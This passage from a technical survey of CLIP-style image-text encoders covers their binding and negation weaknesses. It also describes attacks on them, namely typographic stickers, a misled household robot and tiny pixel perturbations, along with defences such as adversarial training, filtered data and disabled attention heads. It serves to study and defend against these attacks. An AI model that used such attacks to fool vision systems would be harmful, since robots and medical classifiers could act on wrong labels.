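Single vectors do have other limits. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), Weller and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are combinations of top search results that no query vector can retrieve. Lo finds a limit on nested descriptions for encoders that build a text's vector by repeatedly combining and averaging the vectors of its parts. With two parts at each level, every further level halves the difference between the vectors for a description and its swapped version.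 In Lo's simulations with 512-number vectors, this difference could be distinguished from noise only down to the second level. Encoders that work differently could avoid this limit.

Current models don't seem to be near the geometric limits on simple captions. Lo measured the distance between captions such as "a red car and a blue dog" and their swapped versions in 18 text encoders, and the averages ranged from 0.20 to 0.32. The scores of two captions can differ by at most the distance between their vectors, so these distances allow a much larger difference than the 0.02 in the example. The encoders could also have placed the captions about three times as far apart without moving either away from a neutral text listing the same words. The lack of a training reward for separating such captions explains simple binding errors better than a lack of space does.

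### Benchmarks that text alone can solve

A language model can reject "the grass eats the horse" without the photo, because the sentence is implausible. Other ARO captions are scrambled sentences that a grammar checker could reject. A model fine-tuned on rearranged captions can therefore improve its ARO score by learning to reject odd text.

*SugarCrepe* (2023) reduces this problem by using ChatGPT to write more natural wrong captions, then removing the remaining biases. In pairwise comparisons, its wrong captions scored higher on common sense and grammar than those from older methods in 86% of cases on average.

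The difference matters for judging fine-tuning with rearranged captions. In Koishigarina and colleagues' comparison, NegCLIP raised accuracy on one of ARO's scrambled-caption tests from 48% to 86%. The gain on SugarCrepe's swapped captions was smaller but still considerable, from 62% to 75%. NegCLIP did no better than the small CLIP on CLEVR-bind and did worse on NegBench, so training on rearranged captions apparently teaches a model little about negation.

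Implausible wrong captions should make a test easier, so text bias can't explain the original failures. Negation is also a problem for models that answer questions about images. These models usually process the image and question together instead of comparing two vectors, though many take their image encoder from a CLIP-like model. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 vision-language models on 7,379 two-choice questions and found that accuracy dropped substantially when the questions contained negation. As model size increased, performance first fell, then rose.

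### Information lost in the comparison

Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP's encoders discard the information about which attribute belongs to which object, or whether the embeddings contain it but the similarity score fails to use it. They trained linear probes to name the colour of a given object from an image or text embedding alone. On rendered scenes with two objects, the probes were 96% accurate for images and 100% for texts, even for combinations of colour and shape not seen in training. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time.

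A classifier that detects only which two colours are in the scene can get half the answers right without any binding, so the 12% expected from guessing among all eight colours is too low a baseline. A better control is to probe encoders trained to record only which attributes were present. These probes scored 66% for images and 85% for texts. Probes on CLIP's embeddings scored clearly higher, so the embeddings do contain binding information, although the margin for texts is modest.

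In a search task with scenes of up to 35 objects, a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected a red sphere among red cubes and green spheres with over 80% accuracy. Zero-shot prompts did no better than chance on the same images.

One way this can happen is that the two encoders store the pairing differently. Suppose images record it in one coordinate and texts in another. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates, so it never compares the two records. A matrix A that moves the text's record to the right coordinate would fix this:

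$$\text{score}=v\cdot(A\,t)$$

The researchers trained such a matrix with swapped captions and kept both encoders frozen. Accuracy on new combinations in the rendered scenes rose from 58% to 95%. On real photos, it rose from 63% to 82% for ARO's relations and from 62% to 74% for SugarCrepe's swaps, but only from 63% to 69% for ARO's attributes. Existing image vectors remain usable, but accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly.

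These results count against the claim that the two pairings must share one vector. If they did, no probe could separate them. Spatial relations may be different. When Kang and colleagues trained a small network to score pairs of CLIP embeddings, it got 25.4% on WhatsUp, which is chance level.

Their remedy keeps a vector for every patch of the image and every token of the text. The program computes the similarity between each patch and each token, and a small network scores the resulting table. This raised accuracy on WhatsUp from 30.5% to 63.7% and on NegBench from 41.5% to 48.6%. But the version that achieved these gains also lowered accuracy on flower species from 67.7% to 43.7%, and it requires storing many vectors per image instead of one.

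### Small details in large images

An image encoder can also lose information before any comparison. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) found more binding information in CLIP's image representations when the input was 336 pixels wide instead of 224. Mistral's V\*-classification, introduced in *Clipstral*, tests much finer details. It has 191 photos, averaging 2,246 × 1,583 pixels, each with one correct caption and one to three wrong ones. Each photo's captions differ only in one small detail, such as whether the statues on a distant bridge are golden or white.

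All 14 models scored between 36.0% and 45.5% on the full images, where random guessing scores 36.0%. For ten of them, the 95% confidence interval included that baseline. People who could zoom in averaged 98.6%.

In one control, Mistral replaced every photo with a plain grey square and kept the captions. The models scored close to chance, so the captions alone don't reveal the answer. In the other control, it cropped each photo to the region around the detail without reducing its resolution. The table shows some of the results, along with the share of captions too long for each text encoder.

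| Model | Full image | Cropped image | Captions cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding 8B | 45.5% | 68.1% | 0% |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 44.5% | 61.8% | 0% |
| Clipstral | 40.3% | 67.5% | 0% |
| SigLIP 2 g | 39.5% | 54.7% | 33.2% |
| Perception Encoder G | 38.0% | 60.5% | 11.4% |
| Perception Encoder L | 36.6% | 36.6% | 100% |

The last column shows why cropping didn't help Perception Encoder L. Its text encoder accepts only 32 tokens, and if truncation removes the detail that distinguishes the candidate captions, they become identical and the program has to guess. The first three models processed every caption in full and still did badly on the full images, so short text limits can't be the main cause.

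Cropping raised Clipstral's accuracy by 27 points, which suggests the model can recognise many of these details but loses them when it represents a whole large scene. Part of the loss may come from the unusual image size, since Clipstral was trained on images of at most about 1,036 pixels on their longer side. Even with the crop, the best model was more than 30 points behind people, who scored 99.6%.

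## What an attacker can reach, and misleading words in images

CLIP misses small details and word order even when nobody is trying to mislead it, and attackers look for such weaknesses. A system's attack surface is everything an attacker can influence to change its output. For a zero-shot classifier, it has four parts.

| Part | Who can reach it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Anyone who uploads a picture or can put something in front of the camera | Add words to the scene or alter pixels |
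| Prompts and label list | The operator, suppliers of ready-made prompts and, in a search engine, every user | Change the class vectors |
| Training pairs | Anyone whose web pages a developer collects | Change what the model learns |
| Published weights | Anyone, if the model is open-weight | Study a copy, or pass on an altered one |

An attacker with a copy of the weights can measure how each pixel affects the output and test attacks in private. Most deployed systems expose only some of their parts. For example, if a factory camera uses a fixed label list, outsiders can control little beyond the scene in front of it.

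### How transfer enlarges the attack surface

The properties that let CLIP classify new datasets without training on them also give an attacker more ways to fool it. The argument for this has four premises, and each needs qualifying.

CLIP can use any phrase as a class, so an attacker can target any phrase, whereas a conventional classifier can only be made to give another of its fixed answers. But a deployed CLIP classifier still has a label list. If the labels are "car", "van" and "bus", an attacker can at most get a van classified as a car or a bus. The attacker has the full range of targets only where users write their own queries, as in photo search.

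CLIP also learned to read, because captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. An attacker can therefore influence it with ordinary writing, which takes little effort. Classifiers that can't read were already vulnerable to many other attacks. Researchers had made stickers that caused such networks to classify images as a toaster, and a 3D-printed turtle that a network reliably classified as a rifle.

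Many products can share one encoder, so an attacker who finds a weakness in it may be able to exploit it in all of them. Object detectors, medical classifiers, chatbots and some content filters use CLIP-style encoders. This risk is not unique to CLIP, because developers reused networks trained on ImageNet in much the same way. The rest of a product can also weaken an attack or make it worse.

Finally, the training data come from the open web, where anyone can publish a picture with a caption. ImageNet's photos also came from the web, but people checked their labels, whereas nobody checks billions of captions. But one person's pages are a tiny share of such a collection, so how much this access helps an attacker depends on how many bad pairs it takes to do damage.

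Image classifiers were already fragile before zero-shot transfer, but transfer gives an attacker more wrong answers to choose from. Because the model also recognizes written words, an attacker can produce some of those answers without any computation, by adding text to the image.

### Multimodal neurons and the apple labelled "iPod"

In 2005, neuroscientists described single neurons in human brains that responded to photos of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported similar artificial neurons, which are single units in the network, in CLIP's image encoder. One responded to photos of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". The researchers call such units multimodal neurons. They could interpret 76% of the 50 neurons they examined from the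 encoder's last convolutional layer.

The encoder captures some of the meaning of words written in a picture. Goh and colleagues turned single words into pictures, embedded the pictures and looked for each word's nearest neighbours. The neighbours of "xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation". "France" had "Paris" as a neighbour but also "Francis", so spelling still played a part. Goh and colleagues found no case where the encoder connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning.

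If a neuron responds to both a thing and its name, the name might work as a substitute for the thing. The researchers tested this by taping a paper labeled "iPod" to an apple. CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, and Gizmodo reported that it was more confident in this answer than it had been in the correct one. The researchers called this a typographic attack.

In OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, researchers also automated the test by writing a word over a photo eight times. When they wrote "iPod" over a photo of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. For another photo, the model's top answer was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. Writing "pizza" over it lowered "Chihuahua" to 1.5% and raised "pizza" to 83.7%. The writing doesn't have to name the target. According to the paper, a neuron for finance responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so writing "$$$"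 over a photo of a dog can make the model classify it as a piggy bank.

Goh and colleagues describe typographic attacks as "both weaker and stronger" than the toaster stickers. The attacks are weaker because they work only on models with multimodal neurons, and stronger because even a six-year-old could carry one out, without a program or access to the model.

#### Why training leads to this

CLIP's developers noticed during the project that it was learning to read text in images, though they hadn't set out to teach it this. The contrastive loss explains why. Suppose a photo shows a bakery with its name over the door, and the caption includes that name. Many captions in the batch may mention shops or bread, but very few will contain the name, so a model that can read the sign can easily pick the right caption.

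This shortcut is often available in web data. In *Less is More*, a paper from Apple, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found text in about 40% of the images in a collection of 1.1 billion image-caption pairs. A CLIP model trained on the whole collection had a clearly lower loss on ordinary batches than on batches of images without text, evidently because matching was easier when there were words to read.

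Training almost never penalises the model for relying on words in an image. On the web, a picture with "iPod" written on it usually has something to do with iPods, and hardly anyone posts fruit with the wrong name on it. As with swapped captions, a model can therefore reach a very low loss and still be misled by a wrong label.

The softmax can turn a small difference in similarity into a confident mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image of an apple with a note saying "iPod" has a similarity of 0.25 to "apple" and 0.28 to "iPod". With γ at 100, the scores differ by 3, and a two-label classifier gives "iPod" a probability of 95%. The image vector may still represent the apple nearly as strongly as it did without the note. Adding the label "an apple with a note saying iPod" could let the model describe the scene correctly, but the user would have to foresee the attack.

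### How often the words win

The apple and the meerkat are single examples. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 1,162 photos that nine people took with their own phones in homes, shops and traffic. Each photo shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. The photos cover 660 different objects and 206 words, including some that matter for driving, such as "no left turn".

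Each photo has two edited versions. In one, the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note, which removes the word but keeps the note. In the other, they put the word back digitally in a standard font. The model then chooses between two labels, the object's name and the word on the note.

Across 99 contrastive vision-language models, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and digital words by 36. Digital words were therefore more effective on these models, though Westerhoff and colleagues call the two kinds equally effective. Still, among models that did well on clean photos, the two kinds led to the same outcome on about 85% of the images. Larger notes lowered accuracy more.

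The table shows some of the models, along with four that generate text. These four received the photo and a multiple-choice question with the same two options.

| Model | Word painted over | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP, large Vision Transformer, 336 pixels (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| OpenCLIP, medium-sized Vision Transformer | 98.7% | 69.2% |
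| SigLIP, medium-sized Vision Transformer | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the two OpenAI encoders at the top followed the note more often than the object. The test favours the attacker in one respect, because the word on the note is always on the label list. In a real system, the attacker has to guess a label or something close to one. The 26 points therefore measure how strongly these models follow words, not how often an attack on a product would succeed.

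#### Differences between models

Training data made a large difference. Westerhoff and colleagues compared encoders of the same design that the OpenCLIP team had trained on different collections. A model trained on an unfiltered web collection classified 88.7% of the attacked photos correctly, compared with 71.2% for a model trained on the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as the best matches. A plausible reason is that CLIP gives high scores to images containing text that repeats the caption, so the filter keeps the pairs that train a new model to read text in images. The gap supports the objection from MetaCLIP's developers that data filtered with CLIP inherit its biases.

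The number of parameters made no noticeable difference among the 99 models. Vision Transformers that cut the image into smaller patches generally did worse, perhaps because small patches make writing easier to make out, though the largest model in that comparison was an exception. When trained on the same data, SigLIP models averaged 75.8% and CLIP models 69.0%.

The LLaVA results suggest that a product may not fully inherit its encoder's weakness. Both versions of LLaVA use the OpenAI encoder in the second row of the table, which got only 33.9% right by itself. The version with the larger language model got 84.9% right. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information for another network to identify the object, much as CLIP's embeddings contain more about colours and shapes than the similarity score uses. LLaVA also receives a vector for each patch of the image, which a zero-shot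 classifier does not.

However, a bigger language model doesn't reliably make the system more robust. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 lost 28 points, twice as many as the much smaller LLaVA. When the researchers gave LLaVA an encoder that had done better on their test and kept everything else the same, its robustness did not clearly improve and its overall performance fell. The generative models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

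### A robot that fetches the wrong thing

A wrong label can do more harm when a machine acts on it than when it is only attached to a photo. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) studied this with a simulated household robot that must find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. One network outlines the objects in view, and CLIP compares each outlined region with the name of the requested object. If the best similarity exceeds 0.28, the robot records that region in its map as the requested object. Each test added a sticker with the requested object's name to the scene.

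The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). In 37 of these it took the sticker itself. In the other three it took a knife in front of the sticker, because the writing was visible in the background of the region that CLIP scored. It delivered the wrong item in seven of the 40 trials. In the other 33 it carried the item across the home but failed to put it down, as had also happened with the right item before the attack.

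The 59 trials come from a benchmark of 1,199. In the rest, the robot couldn't find, grasp or transport the object even without a sticker, so a failure with one couldn't be attributed to the sticker. Iranmanesh and Liu present 67.8% as an exact figure because they used every suitable trial. It is exact for this benchmark, but as an estimate for other homes it has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, because it rests on only 59 trials.

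A more important limitation is that the researchers introduced the weakness themselves. The original robot labels objects using only its detector, which does not respond to writing. The researchers added CLIP to represent robots that rely on such encoders. They report that stickers also misled an existing CLIP-based navigation robot, but they give no success rate. The study shows how far a labeling error spreads through a robot's system when CLIP chooses the label, but not how many household robots are vulnerable.

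A stricter threshold would not have helped. Without an attack, the wrong objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25 and the right ones between 0.28 and 0.30. A sticker with the right name scored in the same range as the right object, so any threshold that rejects the sticker also rejects the object. In the 19 trials where the attack failed, the sticker scored below 0.28. Iranmanesh and Liu attribute these low scores to viewing angle, obstructions and the way the detector cropped the view.

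They suggest three safeguards outside the encoder: confirming a label from several viewpoints before it enters the map, treating any region that contains printed text as untrusted, and running CLIP again just before the robot grasps something. The last looks weak on their own evidence, because the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for the object, and running the same model again would probably have given the same answer. Treating printed text as untrusted addresses the cause more directly.

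### Defences and their costs

#### Training on images without text

Cao and colleagues changed the training data to remove CLIP's incentive to read words in images. They trained CLIP models for the same number of steps on four versions of the data, then tested the models on ImageNet and on a copy in which every photo had the name of a wrong class written on it, chosen because CLIP tends to confuse that class with the right one.

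| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet with misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| All 1.1 billion, text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| Only the 0.7 billion without text | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Leaving images with text out of training nearly eliminated the effect of the attack and also raised ordinary accuracy. The model apparently learned more about objects when reading was less useful. For a larger model, ordinary accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, but accuracy under attack still rose from 41.5% to 74.6%. Blurring the text helped much less. The captions may still repeat words that are no longer visible in the images, which gives the model nothing useful to learn.

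This approach requires training the model again from scratch. Cao and colleagues concede that such a model may lose the ability to read, and that it will overlook words that belong to the picture, such as the title on a book cover.

#### A learned word before the class name

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, change the prompt and leave both encoders unchanged. They train one vector and insert it before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". This prefix should work for any task that uses class names, unlike a CoOp prompt.

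Training uses pairs of images, an original and a copy with a wrong class name written on it. One part of the loss rewards the right answer on the copy. The other penalises any change the prefix makes to the probabilities for the original. Without this second part, average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 60.9% to 55.4%.

Azuma and Matsui compared the prefix with two earlier defences. One passes CLIP's vectors through a learned linear map intended to separate objects from spelling. The other, PAINT, fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked images and then mixes the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

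| Method | Ordinary images | Digital words | Handwritten words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear map | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

The prefix lowers accuracy on ordinary images the least and does best on handwriting, although every method in the table still has trouble with attacked images. It also keeps stored image vectors valid, so an operator has to recompute only the class vectors.

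RegionCLIP, an object detector whose image encoder was fine-tuned from CLIP's, is still vulnerable to misleading words. When Azuma and Matsui wrote such words on the objects in a standard test, RegionCLIP's score fell from 65.5 to 25.0. The same prefix, without further training, raised the score to 41.0.

#### Switching off the heads that carry text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where the image encoder recognizes written words. A Vision Transformer collects information about the whole image in one summary vector, and components called attention heads control how much each patch contributes to it. They trained linear probes to identify either the object or a word written on the image from the summary vector after each layer. The object probes improved gradually through the network, while the word probes did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the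 second half and were over 99% accurate at the end.

That pattern suggests that a few late heads bring the text in, and Dyslexify finds and disables them:

1. The program adds text to the bottom of 10,000 photos and measures how much of each head's attention goes there.
2. It ranks the heads by that share.
3. Starting from the top, it blocks a head's contribution to the summary vector and leaves it blocked if accuracy on images with misleading words rises.
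4. It stops before ordinary accuracy has fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have brought no gain.

This disabled between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads in five OpenCLIP models, such as 8 of 144 in the smallest. Accuracy on images with misleading words, drawn from 100 ImageNet classes, rose by 17 to 22 points, and accuracy on images from the same classes without such words fell by less than one point. Hufe and colleagues also varied how much these heads attended to the image. More attention made the attack stronger and less made it weaker, which is good evidence that the heads cause the effect.

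The method needs no gradient descent and adds no computation once the heads are switched off. Neither it nor Defense-Prefix is clearly the better defence. On a large model, the method did better than Defense-Prefix on two collections of real photos (71.0% against 62.2%, and 76.4% against 71.8%) but much worse on a third (60.6% against 82.8%).

In an attack on a CLIP-style model that classifies skin lesions, words added to the images lowered accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. The Dyslexify defense raised it back to 81.4%.

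The alteration makes the models worse at reading, and they scored between 8 and 30 points lower than the originals on a word recognition test. The protection also covers only the summary vector, so systems such as LLaVA, which also use the patch vectors, may still receive the text.

Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around the defence. They argue that such attacks aren't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written words. This overstates the defence's strength, because an attacker could use trial and error instead. They also acknowledge that someone might design text to attract more of these heads' attention.

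A much simpler defence beat Dyslexify on the ImageNet test for every model size. A text detector finds the writing in each image, and the program blurs it before passing the image to CLIP. For one large model, accuracy under attack was 79.6% with blurring and 68.8% with Dyslexify, and blurring changed ordinary accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. The operator has to run the detector on every image, and the test used only digitally added words, which may be easier to detect than handwriting. Still, someone who only wants a safer classifier should probably try blurring first.

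### Fault or ability

Whether a model should use the words in an image depends on the task and on who put them there. *Pixels still beat text*, an experiment with CLIP, raised zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10's tiny photos from 87.4% to 100% by adding stickers with the correct class name. The model reads the words as it does in the apple test, but here they are true. A classifier has to read the labels to tell apart two medicines in identical bottles, whereas writing on an image of a skin lesion should not affect the diagnosis.

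The behaviour is therefore only partly a fault in CLIP. The encoder learned a useful pattern from the web, where words in a picture usually describe it. The weakness comes from compressing the object and the writing into one vector and then reducing that vector to one score per label, so the program cannot tell an apple from a note with "apple" written on it.

Cao and colleagues propose using an encoder that ignores text and a separate program that reads it. This seems the soundest arrangement for systems that need to recognize objects and read text, because the operator can decide how much weight to give the text. It doesn't establish whether the text is true, so a robot that reads "cup" on a sticker still needs some reason to believe that there is no cup.

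## Small changes to images and prompts that alter the output

A sticky note that says "iPod" is in plain view, but an attacker can also change CLIP's answer by altering an image so slightly that people don't notice. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Its usual objective is to make the loss on the correct class as large as possible, within a limit ε on how far any one value in the image may move:

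$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

Here x is the image as a list of colour values between 0 and 1, y is the correct class, δ is the perturbation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 1/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most one step, the smallest change the file can record.

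### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each colour value in an image by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "van" and a negative one means "car". A 224 × 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values. In this example, every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and a photo of a van scores 0.40.

Changing one value by 1/255 moves the score by only 0.000004. If every value moves by 1/255 in whichever direction favours "car", the effects add up:

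$$150{,}528\times 0.001\times\tfrac{1}{255}=0.59$$

The score drops to −0.19 and the label becomes "car". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical combined effect is about 0.0015, nearly 400 times smaller, which is why ordinary camera noise does so little harm.

For perturbations this small, CLIP's nonlinear image encoder behaves roughly linearly. The final comparison is exactly linear in the image's embedding $v$, since the sign of $v\cdot(t_{van}-t_{car})$ decides between the two labels, where $t_{van}$ and $t_{car}$ are their text vectors. The perturbation only has to push $v$ a short way along the difference between these vectors.

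### Any text can be the target

An attacker who has a copy of CLIP's weights can compute the vector for any phrase and alter an image so that its vector moves closer to the phrase's, although a fixed list of labels still limits which phrases are useful as targets.

An attacker can also push the embedding away from its original position without using text. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these objectives on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. CLIP's accuracy fell from 63.9% to zero when the attack used the correct class's text or targeted a chosen wrong class, and to 0.1% or less when it used no text. Because the text-free attack doesn't require knowing the label list, it threatens any system that relies on the embedding.

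Nie and colleagues attacked LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder, by altering images using only the encoder, without LLaVA's language model. With changes of up to 16/255, LLaVA's captioning score fell to 21.3% of its score on the original images, and its question-answering score fell to 22.6%. A different attack, computed on several other models, left Qwen2.5-VL with a captioning accuracy of 18.0%, even though its developers had trained its image encoder themselves. A shared encoder makes it easier for an attack to transfer, but attacks can sometimes transfer without one. Both tests allowed changes sixteen times as large as the 1/255 limit, so they don't show that the smallest perturbations transfer equally well.

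### Accuracy at a limit of 1/255

Robust accuracy is the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small CLIP model on 14 datasets, where it classified 62.0% of the ordinary images correctly. With changes to the image limited to 1/255, accuracy fell to 3.1% under PGD, a standard gradient-based attack, and to 0.05% under AutoAttack, a tougher standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) lists similar figures for 15 datasets: 64.8% on ordinary images, 5.1% under PGD and 0.09% under AutoAttack.

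Random guessing would do better, because it is right about half the time on a two-class dataset. These tests assume that the attacker has the model's weights, so they describe the worst case for a model behind a private service.

### Training on perturbed images

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the program attacks the model during training and teaches it to withstand the attack. TeCoA, from 2022, was the first method to do this for zero-shot CLIP. For each labelled ImageNet photo, it looks for the perturbation that most damages the match with the class name's embedding. It then adjusts the image encoder so that the perturbed photo matches the right name again:

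$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

where θ stands for the image encoder's parameters and the average runs over the training photos. The text encoder stays frozen. Researchers then test the model on datasets it hasn't trained on, to see whether the protection carries over along with the ability to classify.

FARE, from 2024, uses no labels or text. It looks for the perturbation that moves the photo's embedding furthest from the one the original encoder $f_{\text{orig}}$ gave the clean photo, and trains the new encoder $f_\theta$ to keep the two close:

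$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\lVert f_{\theta}(x+\delta)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

FARE preserves more of what CLIP had already learned because its target is the old embedding. The table gives averages over the 14 datasets from Xing and colleagues, with AutoAttack at 1/255. AdvFLYP, described below, is their own method.

| Model | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
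|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with two added penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

#### Why robustness costs accuracy

The linear example shows where part of the cost comes from. An attacker with limit ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, so a label survives only if its score exceeds that amount:

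$$\text{score}>\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

A classifier that combines thousands of faint patterns, such as fine texture, can be accurate on ordinary photos and still fail this condition. Training a model to meet it must shift the model towards fewer, stronger patterns, which means losing some faint ones that were useful. CLIP appears to depend heavily on fine detail. In four of its image encoders, Nie and colleagues found that 89% to 95% of the gradient an attacker would use lay in the image's medium and fine detail, not in its broad shapes.

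Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset such as ImageNet also makes the model worse at things the dataset doesn't cover. Xing and colleagues tested PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA that also penalises departures from the original CLIP's predictions. It scored 61.7% on ordinary ImageNet photos, two points above the original CLIP, but 12.3% on the hard photos of ImageNet-A, compared with 29.7% for the original.

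Protection also falls quickly when the changes to an image are larger than those used in training. The models in the table were trained against changes of up to 1/255. When Xing and colleagues raised the attack limit to 4/255, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 32.2% to 2.5% for TeCoA and from 37.7% to 4.0% for the full version of AdvFLYP.

### Full captions and web images

A class name describes only a small part of what a photo shows, but TeCoA computes its training perturbations against class names. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) found in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* that these perturbations cut the average similarity between photo and class name from 0.285 to 0.120, but cut the similarity between photo and full caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. The encoder therefore gets little training in resisting perturbations that affect the rest of the scene, such as its colours and background.

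QT-AFT uses captions of about 50 words that another model writes for the ImageNet photos. It keeps FARE's objective and adds a contrastive loss that matches each perturbed photo to its caption. A medium-sized CLIP was trained this way against pixel changes of up to 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack at the same limit.

| Model | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, attacked | 16 unseen datasets, ordinary | 16 unseen datasets, attacked |
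|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 32.8% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| FARE | 50.6% | 20.0% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| QT-AFT | 51.9% | 19.6% | 51.6% | 25.8% |

TeCoA does best on ImageNet, the dataset it was trained on, but much of that advantage disappears on unseen datasets. FARE's small lead over TeCoA under attack depends on a single dataset, PCAM, where the task is to decide whether a tissue image contains a tumour. FARE scores 48.0% on PCAM both with and without the attack, which is about what a model would get by giving nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, the gain from captions remains, with QT-AFT averaging 24.6% under attack, but TeCoA moves ahead of FARE, 21.8% to 20.7%.

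PCAM also explains why QT-AFT appeared to do worse than FARE on a larger CLIP model. Across 12 unseen datasets, QT-AFT averaged 24.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 25.5% for FARE. With PCAM excluded, QT-AFT led by 24.3% to 23.5%. On ordinary images, it was 2.6 points ahead even with PCAM included.

Waseda and colleagues also replaced the captions with class names, changing nothing else. Accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.9 points on ordinary images and 2.5 points under attack, which is good evidence that the captions help. Removing the adjectives and adverbs from the captions lowered accuracy under attack by 1.5 points. Removing the nouns lowered it by 2.6 points on average but raised accuracy on textures from 14.6% to 20.8%, perhaps because texture labels are words like "striped". These differences are small, and the tests used samples of the datasets, so the ranking of word types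 is less certain than the benefit of captions.

For AdvFLYP, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on a million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M instead of on ImageNet, using CLIP's contrastive loss. For each batch, they perturbed all the images together to raise the loss, then trained the image encoder to match each perturbed image to its caption. This is close to resuming CLIP's original training on perturbed images, except that the text encoder is frozen.

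Web images and captions are noisy, so the researchers added two penalties. The first keeps a perturbed image's embedding close to both the clean image's embedding and the original encoder's embedding of the perturbed image. By itself, it raised ordinary accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged. The second applies the same idea to the model's probabilities over the captions. It raised accuracy under attack from 34.9% to 37.4% and slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.

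The researchers also had a model write captions for ImageNet's photos and trained on the image-caption pairs with the contrastive loss. The resulting model was more robust than the earlier methods but less robust than AdvFLYP, so both the training objective and the variety of the images seem to matter. Varied data also helps CLIP cope with natural changes in style.

### The role of prompts

Researchers usually compute an attack against one template and measure its success with the same template. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) perturbed photos of six kinds of animal to lower their similarity to "A photo of a {label}", and the similarity fell every time. The same perturbations lowered the photos' similarity to a set of descriptions written by a language model in only 64.8% of cases, and in 28.6% when the researchers compared the descriptions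 with separate crops of each photo.

Robust accuracy measured with one prompt may therefore not hold with another. The attacker in this experiment ignored the descriptions, but one who knew them could compute the perturbation against them, so the result does not show that richer prompts are a defence. The experiment also tracked only the right class's score, and the predicted label can still change if a wrong class's score rises more.

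Wording mattered much less among short templates. Zhang and colleagues tested two adversarially trained models with 13 templates, such as "a sketch of a {label}". Each model's robust accuracy, averaged over three sets of everyday objects, varied by a little over 3 points across the templates. Both models did worst with "a photo of a clean {label}".

#### Descriptions in training

The same researchers built descriptions into adversarial training with a method called SAFT. It computes each perturbation against five descriptions of the class at once, choosing those closest to the class name to leave out invented details. SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR, an earlier variant of TeCoA that also trains the model to attend to the right part of a perturbed image. On 15 unseen datasets at 1/255, SAFT raised accuracy from 31.5% to 35.4% under PGD, but only from 28.9% to 30.1% under AutoAttack.

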